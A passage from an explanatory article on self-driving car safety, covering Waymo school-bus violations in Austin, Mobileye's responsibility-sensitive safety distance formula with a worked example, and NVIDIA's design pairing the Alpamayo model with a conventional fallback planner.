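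In one of the Austin cases, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, a car stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arm. Some part of the system had evidently connected a school bus's signals with the duty to wait, whether through a written rule or training, but the information it received about the signals was false. A reasoner that accepted the worker's answer would also have concluded, by a valid derivation, that the car could proceed.

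A better rule might have helped in both cases. Engineers could require the car to treat any stopped school bus as if its lights were flashing until the car has detected that they are off. In Atlanta that rule would have kept the car waiting, provided it had recognised the bus. Engineers could also require a car that has already stopped to wait until its own cameras detect the stop arm folding back, whatever a remote worker answers. These rules would sometimes delay cars behind parked buses, but the delay seems acceptable. They also depend on distinguishing "off" from "unknown", which an ontology language does by default. Programmers can build that distinction into ordinary code too, but they can easily lose it there.

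The public accounts don't give a cause for every Austin case, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many came from missed lights, wrong answers or a faulty rule. The violations continued after the first update, which suggests more than one cause. Derivation traces would have been valuable here, because an investigator with all 19 could sort the cases in an hour. Cases where the lights never entered the graph would go to the perception team, and cases where they did would go to whoever wrote the rules.

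### Distance rules without a graph

Engineers who want provable rules don't need a knowledge graph to get them. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, published *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It sets out responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, a small set of formulas for what a careful driver must do. One covers the gap to the vehicle ahead:

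d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the vehicle ahead. ρ is the response time, and a is the most that the car behind might accelerate before it responds. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. The formula works like the earlier one for the German distance rule, but the two vehicles can have different speeds.

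If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 15.3 metres before it brakes and 80.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 56.3 metres, so the gap must be at least about 39 metres. If the gap shrinks to that value and the rear car responds as the formula assumes, it can't hit the front car. The proof applies to every pair of cars that stays within the limits, however unusual the traffic around them.

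Similar formulas cover sideways distances, and other rules deal with hidden pedestrians and right of way, which a car must not insist on if another driver fails to yield. The whole model fits into a short program that tests a proposed path, whatever kind of planner produced it. This provides the kind of veto that advocates want from a knowledge graph, with a fraction of the labour.

The guarantee depends on accurate braking limits and accurate perception. If the front car can brake at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the safe distance is 45 metres, and a car following at 39 may hit it. Someone has to choose these limits, and cautious values make the car slow and easy to cut in on. The car also calculates no safe distance for a vehicle its sensors miss. Mobileye addresses this by building two perception systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, hoping they seldom make the same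 mistake.

RSS also covers less of the law than a graph could. It has no category for school buses, so a car that passes one slowly, at a safe distance from everything it can detect, may satisfy every distance formula and still break the law. Engineers could add the duty to stop as another condition in the program, which would be sensible if there were only a handful of such duties. An ontology becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds of them, with different versions for each country and terms that several suppliers have to share.

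### NVIDIA's second planner

At the CES trade fair in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described another way to combine learned and conventional driving, in which a car runs two complete driving systems side by side. One is built on Alpamayo, the model that writes out its reasoning. The other is a simpler, conventional modular system that engineers can trace step by step. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation, and otherwise switches to the simpler system.

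This design doesn't require anyone to verify Alpamayo in full, or to believe its written reasons, which are only weakly linked to the path. Engineers have to verify the evaluator instead. If Alpamayo proposed a fatal manoeuvre once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), the evaluator would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 to meet the EU's suggested target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the conventional system would have to handle every one it caught safely. If the evaluator is itself a neural network, engineers face the same verification problem, though for a narrower task.

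The conventional system also receives the situations that are hardest for Alpamayo. At a junction where a police officer is overruling the lights, a simpler planner may be able to do little more than stop. Explicit traffic rules could help the evaluator here, because breaking a written rule is a clear reason to reject a plan, even when the network that proposed it assigned it high confidence. These rules could come from a knowledge graph, formulas like Mobileye's or ordinary code. Huang's description didn't specify which rules, if any, the evaluator applies.
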